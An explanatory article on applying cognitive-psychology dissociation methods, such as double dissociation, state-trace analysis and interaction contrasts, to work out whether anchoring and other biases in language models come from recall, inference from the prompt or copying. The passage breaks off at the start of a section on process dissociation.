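# Using dissociation experiments from cognitive psychology to find out why language models are biased

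## Two explanations for a biased answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training from an enormous body of writing. Its answers are sometimes biased, meaning they shift systematically in response to something that should affect them less or not at all. Many of these shifts have two competing explanations. The model may recall a fact, an association or a stock answer from its training, or it may draw a conclusion from something in the text it has just received. Psychologists faced much the same problem with human judgment and addressed it with dissociation experiments, which change one suspected cause while holding the other steady and record which answers change. Researchers now run such experiments on language models.

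Suppose a language model reads that a slot machine stopped on 49, then answers a question whose correct answer is 27 days. The slot machine is irrelevant to the question, but the model's estimate rises. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) ran this test on four models, using 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. For comparison, they replaced the number in the slot-machine sentence with a string of X's. High numbers raised the average answer by 2 to 20 percent of the range of options, depending on the model, and low numbers lowered it by 4 to 14 percent. If the options run from 15 to 49 days, 20 percent of the range is about seven days.

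Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the stray number an anchor. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) found that anchoring also occurs in people, even when nobody asks them to compare the anchor with the answer.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or parts of numbers. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it begins to answer, including everything specific to the case at hand. The weights are the numerical values, usually billions of them, that store what the model has learned. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers.

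The model combines the two to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The gap between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. In one model that Owusu and colleagues tested, a high anchor reduced the correct answer's logit lead over the anchor's answer by 2.29 on average, and a reduction of that size divides the odds by about ten. After computing the probabilities, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

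Willison (2023) quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who gives the example of a prompt that reads "The first person to walk on the Moon was". According to Shanahan, the model's real task is to work out which words are most likely to come next. The name Neil Armstrong isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights.

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train it further on human instructions, then reward it for the kind of reply people prefer when they compare two. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind most chatbots. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes this training sequence.

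### Three routes from the number to the estimate

One possible explanation is that the number 49 makes some of the model's stored knowledge easier to recall. The weights hold many associations with the subject of the question, and the number would strengthen those that fit a larger answer, much as in one theory of human anchoring. This is *retrieval-driven bias*, a bias caused by recalling facts, associations or stock answers from the weights. ("Retrieval" here does not mean fetching documents from a database, as it often does.) Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer case than the slot machine. They gave well-known physical constants and units of measure new values and told models to answer accordingly. Although the prompt was correct, the models kept drifting back to the values memorised in their weights, which acted as the anchor, and the larger models did worse.

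The model may instead use the number as a hint. People who write questions rarely include a number for no reason, so in ordinary text a number just before a question is often a fair clue to the answer. *Context-inference-driven bias* is a bias caused by treating something in the prompt as evidence about the answer, the situation or what the user wants.

The third route is *context copying*, in which the model repeats a token from the prompt, or drifts towards it, without treating it as evidence. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting a single random word such as "Promotion" in front of a question about the colour of mangoes raised the word's logit. The same happened in all five models tested, with related sentences, unrelated sentences and random words. Such tokens usually start with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the context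 could multiply it by 10 to 100, which still leaves "Promotion" an unlikely answer. A number that was already plausible starts with a much higher probability, so a similar increase might make it the model's most likely answer.

Copying depends partly on meaning, which makes it harder to tell from inference. Niu and colleagues found that false statements in the prompt ("bananas are green") raised the probability of their tokens more than true ones did. A follow-up on whole sentences, *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), separately measures how much likelier the model becomes to repeat a sentence from the prompt and how much that sentence shifts the probability of any other reply. Making the same two measurements would be useful for numbers. Pure repetition should make 49 more likely and leave the probabilities of 40 and 45 roughly unchanged, whereas a hint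 or recalled facts should make the neighbouring numbers more likely too.

A cue's position in the prompt may have a separate effect. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue that models that read from left to right unavoidably favour early information, because each token can draw only on the ones before it, so the first tokens feed into more of the calculation. They extend the argument to anchoring, but there their proof shows only that an earlier number has some influence on the answer, not that the estimate must move towards that number. Architecture may not fully explain position bias either. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examines programs that match questions to documents. Some of them favour early text even without the left-to-right restriction, and in eight models of varied design, the training data determined which position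 they favoured.

### Measuring the pull

The usual measure of anchoring is the anchoring index. Researchers ask the same question many times after a high anchor and many times after a low one, and compute

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

With anchors of 10 and 50 and median estimates of 20 and 40, the index is (40 − 20) ÷ (50 − 10), or 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. The eleven models they tested, all from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.28 and 0.62 on questions that first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor.

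An index of 0.5 is compatible with all three causes. The index can also miss one of them. If a model copies the anchor in 40 percent of its runs and answers 30 in the rest, the median is 30 for anchors of both 10 and 50, so the index is zero. The mean estimates would be 22 and 38, which would give an index of 0.4.

Looking at the model's probabilities catches this. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) compares the probabilities of candidate numbers after low and high anchors. But if the comparison is reduced to an average, the result is ambiguous again. Moving a tenth of the probability from 27 days to 49 raises the average by 2.2 days, and so does raising every guess by 2.2 days, though these seem to be quite different processes.

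More data of the same kind will not show why a model gave a biased answer. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports over 2.8 million responses from 45 models to scenarios covering eight biases. Across all eight, between 17.8 and 57.3 percent of responses fitted the bias, depending on the model. The paper illustrates anchoring with a prompt that mentions 130,000 travellers on Florida's interstates and then asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, since the true figure is above 20 million. A model could produce such an answer by recalling the population of some Florida city, by taking the traffic figure as a clue to the scale, or by echoing its digits. The scoring has three categories (biased, unbiased, unrelated), and the answer is scored as biased in all of these cases.

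The survey varied the amount of detail in the prompt. More detail reduced most of the biases by up to 14.9 percent, but it worsened the tendency to blame behaviour on character by up to 8.8 percent. Neither change shows what causes the biases, because extra detail gives the model both new evidence and new cues for recall.

### Why the cause matters

If the bias comes from stored associations, developers have to change the training data or train the model further, because no prompt can remove associations from the weights. If the model uses the number in the prompt as a hint, telling it to ignore the number is a sensible and easy fix. If the model is copying the number, that instruction may do nothing, and "ignore the 49" puts a second 49 into the prompt. Rewording the prompt to leave out the number would probably work better.

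Remedies chosen without regard to the cause have a patchy record. Huang and colleagues tried several on two small instruction-tuned models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, and none removed anchoring:

- Asking for careful thought raised the share of questions that showed anchoring, from 34.7 to 36.8 percent in Llama and from 40 to 43 percent in Qwen.
- Further training on unbiased conversations lowered the share to 33.3 and 37 percent.
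- Having the model set out a standard for its answer first, and then reason from it, brought Llama down to 24.7 percent and left Qwen about where it was.

Oddly, giving the models helpful background facts left Qwen's share unchanged and raised Llama's to 50.5 percent. If Llama anchored only because it lacked knowledge, the facts should have reduced its anchoring. They may have given it more numbers to anchor on, but the experiment cannot show whether they did.

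Even a remedy that reduces a bias is weak evidence about its cause. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, warned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older models, about a bias by name, and this reduced several biases in how the models judged pairs of texts. The warning may have corrected an inference, but the name of the bias could just as well have led the models to recall stored text about how a careful judge behaves.

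### What each cause predicts

The way forward is to find conditions under which the causes predict different answers. Three are especially useful for anchoring.

| Cause | Well-known fact | Invented content | Cue declared random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-driven bias | Little pull, because the stored answer wins | Little pull, because the weights hold nothing specific for the number to bring up | Pull remains |
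| Context-inference-driven bias | Little pull, because the hint adds nothing | Strong pull, because the number is the only evidence | Pull shrinks or disappears |
| Context copying | Little pull, because the correct answer's lead is too large | Strong pull, often onto the exact number | Pull remains |

The column for well-known facts can't identify the cause by itself because all three causes would produce the same result there. Identifying a single cause takes two further tests: using invented content, which separates recall from the other two causes, and stating that the cue is random, which separates inference from the other two.

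In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) compared anchoring on known facts and invented quantities in one model, gpt-oss-120B. The median anchoring index was exactly zero on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. This difference is hard to explain if the anchoring comes from recall. Inference or copying could still explain it, and Bose points out that relying on the only number available is arguably rational rather than biased.

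For the last column, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, presents the same number once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. The difference between the two anchoring indices measures how much the model's use of the number depends on its source. Jhang also warns against reading too much into answers that match a cue exactly. In another experiment in the study, a smaller answer scale made exact matches much rarer but also made the answers less accurate. It is unclear whether the models copied less or the new scale just made the matching number harder to give.

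These predictions are tendencies. A model asked about an invented commodity can still recall the price of a similar real one. A model may also have learned that people who call a number random sometimes include it for a reason.

The causes can also combine, because a prompt can trigger recall. Niu and colleagues gave a Llama model the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations were words like "love" and "football". When they added a sentence about Russia's primary language in front, the top continuations shifted to Spanish, even though the added sentence doesn't mention Spanish. The added sentence made clear what kind of answer was expected, but the word itself came from the model's weights.

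Something similar may happen with famous experiments. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, people heard a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third went along with it. Bose notes that a model that does the same might be giving in to pressure, playing the part of a subject in an experiment it has identified, or reproducing published results from memory. On the textbook version of the task, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. The behaviour seems to have needed both the name in the prompt and what the model's weights had stored about Asch, unless the name simply worked as an instruction to conform, a possibility Bose leaves open.

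## What a double dissociation can and cannot prove

Dissociation experiments come from the study of brain injury. A neuropsychologist who suspects that two abilities depend on different mechanisms looks for a patient who has lost one ability and kept the other. This pattern is called a *single dissociation*. In experiments without injuries, the term applies whenever a manipulation changes one measure but not another.

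A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems, because the impaired ability may just be the harder one. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but struggle to run even though both need the knee. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), quotes a similar example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones probably uses the same damaged system for both, and rare words demand more of it.

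Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a better test in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same damage spares touch, sight may just be more vulnerable to that damage. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch. He called the combined pattern a *double dissociation*.

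Reading disorders provide a well-known example of a double dissociation. English has regular words such as "mint", whose spelling shows how to pronounce them, and irregular words such as "pint", whose pronunciation a reader has to know. People can also read aloud made-up words such as "slint". Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), compares two patients. KT, who had surface dyslexia, read every regular word and every made-up word correctly but only 47 percent of irregular words. People with this disorder tend to rhyme "pint" with "mint". WB, who had phonological dyslexia, read 90 percent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones.

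Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients' reading problems. If made-up words were harder than irregular ones, KT should have struggled with them most, and if irregular words were harder, WB should have lost those first. The *dual-route model* proposes that readers have two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words in memory and one that converts letters to sounds by rule. On this account, KT's injury damaged the look-up route and WB's damaged the rule-based one. Similarly, a language model's answer may come from memory or from working with the text it is given.

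### The assumptions behind the inference

WB's injury removed something needed for reading made-up words. WB could still read real words, so reading those doesn't require it. KT's injury damaged something needed for reading irregular words, but KT still got a perfect score on made-up words, so reading those doesn't require what KT lost. Each task therefore uses something the other doesn't need, although the two routes may share other parts, such as the one that recognises letters.

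According to Davies, this kind of argument relies on three assumptions:

- *Modularity*: the mind consists of components that work somewhat independently.
- *Subtractivity*: an injury can impair or remove components but cannot add new ones, and the undamaged components carry on as before.
- *Universality*: healthy people all have the same arrangement of components. Otherwise KT and WB might have read in different ways before their injuries.

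An experiment that doesn't use brain-injured patients also relies on the assumption that each manipulation affects only one process. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, write that most, if not all, psychologists would reject this assumption. Time pressure, for example, could easily disrupt both recall and reasoning.

### How one process can produce the pattern

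Some apparent double dissociations only reflect differences in how much damage patients have. Suppose tasks X and Y use the same system. As damage increases, scores on X fall steadily, while scores on Y hold up at first and then collapse. A mildly injured patient might score 60 on X and 90 on Y, and a severely injured one 20 on X and 10 on Y. The first patient does better on Y than on X, and the second does better on X than on Y, even though both have damage to the same system.

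Davies explains that Shallice's solution is to compare the patients with each other on each task. In this example, the mildly injured patient does better on both tasks. A convincing case needs each patient to do better than the other on one task. A single system cannot produce that pattern as long as more damage never improves a score. KT and WB seem to meet this standard. KT did far better on made-up words, and WB did better on irregular words if WB's 90 percent score on real words also holds for irregular ones.

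Even a double dissociation leaves other explanations possible. Both tasks may use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees. There may also be no separate components at all, which Shallice illustrates with patients who have blind patches in different parts of their vision. One patient may see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another may have the reverse. Both positions are on one continuous map in the brain, so the double dissociation does not show that each has its own module.

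Dunn and Kirsner object that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. For example, the process might raise one measure and lower the other. If a language model had a single tendency to rely on the prompt over its memory, strengthening that tendency would raise the anchoring index and lower the model's score on well-known facts that the prompt contradicts. Weakening it would do the opposite.

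Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a *reversed association* instead, in which two measures change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. A single process cannot produce this pattern if each measure depends on it monotonically, meaning that the measure only ever rises or only ever falls as the process gets stronger. Two such measures would always change in the same direction if the process affects them the same way, and always in opposite directions if it doesn't.

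*Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) accepts this argument but rejects the further claim that the processes behind a reversed association must be independent. In its counterexample, one process has strength p and the other has strength −p², so p determines both. As p increases, a task score equal to their sum, p − p², rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on another task rises throughout, the two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions. A reversed association therefore rules out a single process with monotonic effects, but one underlying cause may still drive both processes. In language models, that cause could be something as general as model size.

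### Damage to a single network

Psychologists also model the mind with small artificial neural networks, called connectionist networks, which they can damage deliberately to see what happens. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a network that mapped the spelling of a word to its meaning and used the same connections for concrete and abstract words. Davies describes the results. Removing 20 percent of the connections that carry information forward from the spelling severely impaired the network's performance on abstract words and largely spared its performance on concrete ones. Removing 70 percent of the connections that refine a first guess at the meaning impaired performance on concrete words more.

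The difference came from how the network represented meanings. Concrete words had more features (a dog has legs, runs and is a mammal), and these features tended to occur together. As long as the refining connections worked, the network could recover a concrete word from a poor first guess. Abstract words had fewer features to support this recovery, so they depended more on a good first guess.

The double dissociation reflected a real division in the network, between producing a first estimate of a word's meaning and refining it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that one part handled abstract words and the other concrete ones. Bullinaria argues that when researchers control for network size and word frequency, networks without modules produce only single dissociations, but regards the disagreement with Plaut as mainly about terminology.

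Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, which had no separate units for refining a guess. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. This suggests that random damage to one set of connections can produce both deficits. But their standard was lenient, because they counted any copy with a larger error on one kind of word, no matter how small the difference. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, chance alone could easily make a few do worse on abstract words and a few do worse on concrete words.

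In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue that the opposite deficits in their single-route network arise mainly by chance, as the two tails of a bell curve. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* uses a simple electrical system to argue that double dissociations typically also fail to reveal the modules that a system does have.

### Plotting one measure against the other

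State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, uses a graph instead of looking for unaffected measures. Each condition is a point, with its score on one measure on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. If the conditions differ only in one underlying quantity, or latent variable, and both measures depend on it monotonically, all the points lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls.

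Suppose a researcher asks a language model about well-known facts and about invented facts that appear in the prompt. Conditions A and B differ by one change to the prompt, and C and D differ by another. The table shows two possible results for D.

| Condition | Well-known facts (% correct) | Invented facts (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 60 |
| D, if one curve fits | 80 | 90 |
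| D, if no curve fits | 70 | 90 |

The result of 80 and 90 makes this a textbook double dissociation. Going from A to B improves only the well-known facts, and going from C to D improves only the invented ones. But a single curve that never turns down passes through all four points, so the clarity of the prompt could be the only difference between the conditions. Greater clarity would at first help only with well-known facts. Once the model was giving all the well-known facts it had learned, further clarity would help only with invented ones.

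No such curve fits the result of 70 and 90. Both scores rise from A to C, which rules out a falling curve. From C to D, one score falls by 10 points while the other rises by 30, which rules out a rising curve. This pattern is called a reversed association, and a single latent variable with monotonic effects cannot explain it.

The whole conclusion depends on that 10-point fall. If each score comes from 100 separate questions, the standard error of the difference between 80 and 70 percent is about 6 points, so the fall could well be noise. With 1,000 questions, the standard error shrinks to about 2 points.

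Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, argue that a dissociation has no evidential value by itself, because an unchanged score is a borderline case. A single curve would still fit if the score had risen slightly, but not if it had fallen far enough. Collecting more dissociations of this kind doesn't help. An interaction contrast, which compares the sizes of differences, can also mislead when scores bunch up near the top or bottom of a scale.

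One example comes from research on how people learn categories. Holding something else in memory made it harder to learn categories that followed a rule but had little effect on learning other categories. The original researchers saw this as evidence of two learning systems. But when Newell, Dunn and Kalish left out participants who had failed to learn anything, the results were consistent with a single curve.

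Stephens, Matzke and Hayes applied the method more widely in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019) and concluded that most of the evidence for two category-learning systems disappears. In *State trace analysis* (2022), Ashby and Bamber object that the dissociations predicted in the 28 studies at issue were single ones, which are compatible with a single curve. Finding a single curve therefore doesn't show that the dissociations were absent, but it does rule out a double dissociation in Ashby and Bamber's stricter sense, where one score rises and the other falls between the same two conditions.

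Researchers also cannot use a graph to count mental systems. Ashby and Bamber illustrate this with a cannonball, whose two launch speeds, horizontal and vertical, determine its maximum height, time in the air and distance travelled. One could reasonably call the flight a single process, because it follows Newton's laws, or two processes, because gravity affects only the vertical motion. Dunn and colleagues agree that the method counts latent variables and that researchers have no settled definition of a system.

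Even the number of latent variables is uncertain. Several variables may change together and produce a single curve. One variable can also produce a curve that rises and then falls if its effect on one of the measures isn't monotonic. Ashby and Bamber would accept such a curve as evidence of one variable, but distinguishing it from a scatter of points takes many more than four conditions.

### Support for one theory over another

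Teuber wrote that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but later defenders have claimed less. Shallice complained in 1988 that researchers were treating explanations in terms of separate systems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". Davies and the psychologist Max Coltheart describe the reasoning as inference to the best explanation, in which researchers favour whichever available theory best accounts for the evidence. Davies points out that other sciences work in the same way, and that researchers don't generally dismiss reaction-time evidence because it falls short of proof.

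In the 1960s, for example, the leading theory of memory held that information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory because he could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. Another patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally, which Shallice at first thought "theoretically impossible". The leading theory could not explain both patients. A theory with another way into long-term memory could, though the two cases did not prove any particular theory.

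In reading research, the double dissociation became less decisive evidence for two mechanisms as single-mechanism models improved. Supporters of the dual-route model had argued that no single mechanism could pronounce both irregular and made-up words. Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland then trained one network on 2,897 words, and it pronounced over 97 percent of them correctly. It was poor at made-up words, but a later network pronounced those about as well as people do.

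The theory that grew out of this work also has two routes, one of which goes through a word's meaning. It can explain both surface and phonological dyslexia, so cases like KT and WB no longer help researchers choose between it and the dual-route model. Researchers now argue over other evidence, such as patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read irregular words correctly.

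Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how much a double dissociation should count:

odds of two routes after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence with two routes ÷ probability with one route).

If the evidence is ten times as likely with two routes as with one, but earlier findings favoured a single route by 20 to 1, a single route is still more likely, by 2 to 1.

Plunkett and Bandelow's work, which Davies describes, helps estimate how likely a double dissociation is in a system with only one route. They trained a single-route network to form English plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 13,720 ways, each time removing a random 1 percent of its connections. Their strictest definition of a dissociation required a damaged network to keep at least 95 percent of its original performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50 percent on the other. By that definition,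 126 damaged networks could still handle regular verbs but not irregular ones, and one showed the reverse. Davies puts the probability of a double dissociation, in which two damaged networks picked at random show opposite deficits, at about 1.3 in a million.

Researchers rarely pick cases at random, so a double dissociation is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Someone who searched 10,000 networks damaged this way would expect to find about 90 with the common deficit and would have a roughly even chance of finding at least one with the rare deficit. The calculation also requires the corresponding probability for a network with two routes, which Davies suggests obtaining by damaging such a network. The relative frequency of the two deficits may help distinguish one route from two. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route makes one deficit more common than the other, whereas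 separate modules need not.

### Applying the inference to a neural network

Some of the assumptions are easier to satisfy with a language model than with a brain. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so researchers can compare the effects of many manipulations without worrying that the copies differed beforehand. Separately trained models can differ, however. In a 1997 simulation of reading, Plaut found that changing two training settings changed how the network divided the work between its two routes. A dissociation in one model may therefore reveal little about another, even if both have the same design.

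Subtractivity, the assumption that damage removes part of a system without otherwise changing it, is only partly safe for language models. With its weights fixed, a model cannot relearn a lost skill as a patient might. But removing a component gives the remaining ones inputs unlike those they received in training, which may cause further errors. Removing random components of the same size shows how much damage to expect from this disruption alone. It also shows how often opposite deficits arise by chance, which matters when researchers search through thousands of components and report the most striking results.

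Modularity is the least supported assumption, as Plaut's network shows. Opposite effects on questions about well-known and invented facts would not prove that a model has separate parts for recall and inference. The model might use the same components for both kinds of question but rely on some of them more for one kind than for the other.

An anchoring index based on medians can miss copying, so a manipulation could raise copying from 10 to 40 percent of runs and appear to have no effect. To rule out a single tendency to rely on the prompt as the explanation, researchers also need a reversed association. Testing for one requires some conditions likely to move recall and anchoring in the same direction and others likely to move them in opposite directions.

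Finally, the experiment has to distinguish between the explanations in dispute. Even a perfect double dissociation between recalling facts and using the prompt would not show whether inference or copying caused a bias. That requires a further manipulation, such as telling the model that the number is random.

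## Measuring two influences in one response

A double dissociation needs two measures, but researchers often have only one, and both suspected causes contribute to it. For example, a model's estimate may rise partly because the anchor strengthened some stored associations and partly because the model used it as a hint about the answer. Psychologists separate such contributions in two main ways. They can vary both causes and check whether their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, or compare a condition where the causes favour the same response with one where they favour different responses.

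### Adding up stages

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to time mental processes by subtraction. If one task requires process A and another requires A and then B, the difference in response times should be the duration of B. This works only if adding B leaves A unchanged. Sternberg (2001) says in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* that researchers have often left that assumption untested.

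In Saul Sternberg's additive-factors method, introduced in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the experimenter keeps the task the same and varies two of its features, called factors. Suppose the task has two stages, and the response time is the sum of their durations. If one factor lengthens only the first stage and the other lengthens only the second, changing both slows the response by the sum of their separate effects. If the factors interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the level of the other, researchers usually conclude that both influence a common stage.

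The *interaction contrast* measures the departure from addition:

IC = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

Y is the average response, and its two digits give the levels of the two factors (0 for low, 1 for high). Suppose people take 500 milliseconds to recognise a clear, common word, 560 if the word is blurred and 580 if it is rare. If the effects add, a blurred rare word should take 640. If it takes 700, the contrast is 700 − 560 − 580 + 500, or 60 milliseconds.

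Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, discusses an experiment in which people named the colour of a word's letters. They were slower when the word named another colour, such as "red" in green letters, and also when the letters were paler. The two effects added, which fits one stage for identifying the colour and a later one for retrieving and pronouncing its name.

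Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney had argued that a single process could also produce additive effects. Sternberg replied that the effects in their simulation were not additive. If they had been, the delay from a conflicting word, compared with a neutral one, would have been the same at all five levels of colour strength, but it varied between 1.00 and 1.77 (in arbitrary units).

Sternberg accepts that additive effects are evidence for separate stages but not proof of them. Some models in which one process starts before another has finished also predict additive effects. But all the alternatives Sternberg knew of in 2013 still had distinct processes, each sensitive to a different factor.

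An interaction is weaker evidence for a shared stage, because separate processes can also interact if they run at the same time. In the table, two processes each take 300 milliseconds, or 400 when a factor slows them.

| Arrangement | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 600 | 700 | 800 | 0 |
| In parallel, and the response needs both | 300 | 400 | 400 | −100 |
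| In parallel, and the response needs only the faster | 300 | 300 | 400 | +100 |

James Townsend and Georges Nozawa developed this idea in 1995. Durations vary from trial to trial, so they calculated the contrast across the whole distribution of response times. As Gondan explains in *Interaction contrasts for choice responses*, they showed that serial and parallel arrangements give the contrast different shapes. For this result to hold, each factor must affect only its own process, and a slowed process must be less likely to have finished at any given moment than one at normal speed.

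### Substitutes for response time

Response time is a poor measure of how hard a question is for a language model, because a standard model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token. Researchers could instead measure the log-odds of the biased answer against the unbiased one, or count the reasoning tokens the model writes before it answers.

Log-odds are precise, and researchers can read them directly from any model whose logits are available. But separate influences on log-odds need not add, whereas the durations of successive stages add up to the total response time. Sternberg argues that additive effects are evidence for separate processes only if some plausible mechanism would make those processes add on the chosen scale. Additive effects on the square root of response time, for example, would mean little, because no plausible mechanism produces them.

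Additive effects on log-odds may even be evidence for a single process. Sternberg considers people trying to detect a faint visual pattern. If two detectors work independently, a person misses the pattern only when both fail, so the probabilities of failure multiply. With failure rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the person misses it 20 percent of the time. Under some conditions, two factors instead have additive effects on the log-odds of a miss. Sternberg can easily explain this with one detector that responds to both factors, but sees no plausible explanation with two detectors.

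The components of a language model add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes the logits, so the effects of separate causes can add. However, later components respond to what earlier ones have added, so separate causes can also interact. A single component could also respond to two cues and add their effects.

Reasoning length is closer to response time because the model writes its tokens one after another. Tokens used to recall facts could add to those used to assess a hint. But length also depends on the reasoning style the model learned in training, and a cue can change the answer without making the reasoning longer.

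### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose two cues in a prompt each add 2 to the log-odds of a biased answer.

| Cues in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| First only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Second only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |

The interaction contrast is 0 in log-odds. In probabilities it is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50, or about −0.28, so the cues appear to weaken each other. If the log-odds start at −6 instead, each cue alone raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.018, and both together raise it to 0.119. The contrast in probabilities is then about +0.09, so the cues appear to strengthen each other.

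Neither scale is automatically right. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The same increase in speed saves less time when the initial speed is higher.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, shows how this can mislead psychologists. In a hypothetical experiment, recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the probability of recall, which the experiment measures, relates to the quality of the information in memory. Loftus tries four functions that could link the two. Forgetting is still faster in that condition with two of them, equally fast in both conditions with the third,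 and slower with the fourth.

If researchers know only that the function is monotonic, they can interpret an interaction only when it is a *crossover*, in which a factor raises the response at one level of the other factor and lowers it at the other level. Suppose extra detail in a prompt raises the share of biased answers from 40 to 60 percent for well-known subjects and lowers it from 70 to 50 percent for invented ones. A monotonic change of scale can stretch or shrink these two effects, or reverse both, but they will still go in opposite directions.

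A two-by-two experiment yields three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction. *Buy three but get only two* gives the related rule that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the table of cues, each cue raises the probability by 0.24 on average. That effect is only 0.14 above or below the average depending on whether the other cue is present, so the interaction is the smallest effect.

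Researchers can convert the results to the scale they care about if they know the exact function, but knowing only that it is S-shaped, like the function that turns log-odds into probabilities, doesn't help. For language models, they know exactly how log-odds become probabilities, but not how the strength of a recalled association or an inference translates into log-odds.

Psychologists have often overlooked the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions published in the journal *Psychology and Aging* in 2008 and classified only four as impossible to remove by changing the scale. When they asked 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, to judge conclusions from made-up experiments, only four recognised that an interaction could be removed this way.

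Response times have the same problem when researchers use them to measure something other than time. In a standard model of quick decisions, people accumulate evidence until they have enough to respond. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger drop in the rate of accumulation than slowing from 600 to 650.

### Floor and ceiling effects

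A *floor effect* occurs when responses are so close to the lowest possible value that they can hardly fall further. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the highest possible value. In the table of cues, the first cue raises the probability to 0.88, and the second adds only 0.10. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard both effects as symptoms of the more general problem that equal changes in an underlying process need not produce equal changes in the response.

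These effects are especially troublesome when a factor seems to have an effect in one condition and none in another. If its effect in the second condition is exactly zero, no change of scale can remove the interaction, because equal values stay equal on every scale. But a statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that the effect is exactly zero, and small effects are hardest to detect near a floor or ceiling. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore call such interactions "borderline nonremovable".

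Bose's finding that anchors moved the median estimate for invented quantities but not for known facts fits this description. Suppose the anchor always adds 3 to the log-odds of the answer that matches it. For an invented quantity, that answer might start at even odds, and its probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.95. For a well-known fact, it might start at log-odds of −10, and its probability would rise from about 0.00005 to 0.0009. A researcher who asked about the known fact 100 times would probably never see the anchor's answer, and the median wouldn't move. The results would look different even though the anchor had the same effect on the log-odds.

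Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the log-odds directly. When the log-odds aren't available, they can choose questions for which the biased answer is about equally likely without the anchor.

### Process dissociation

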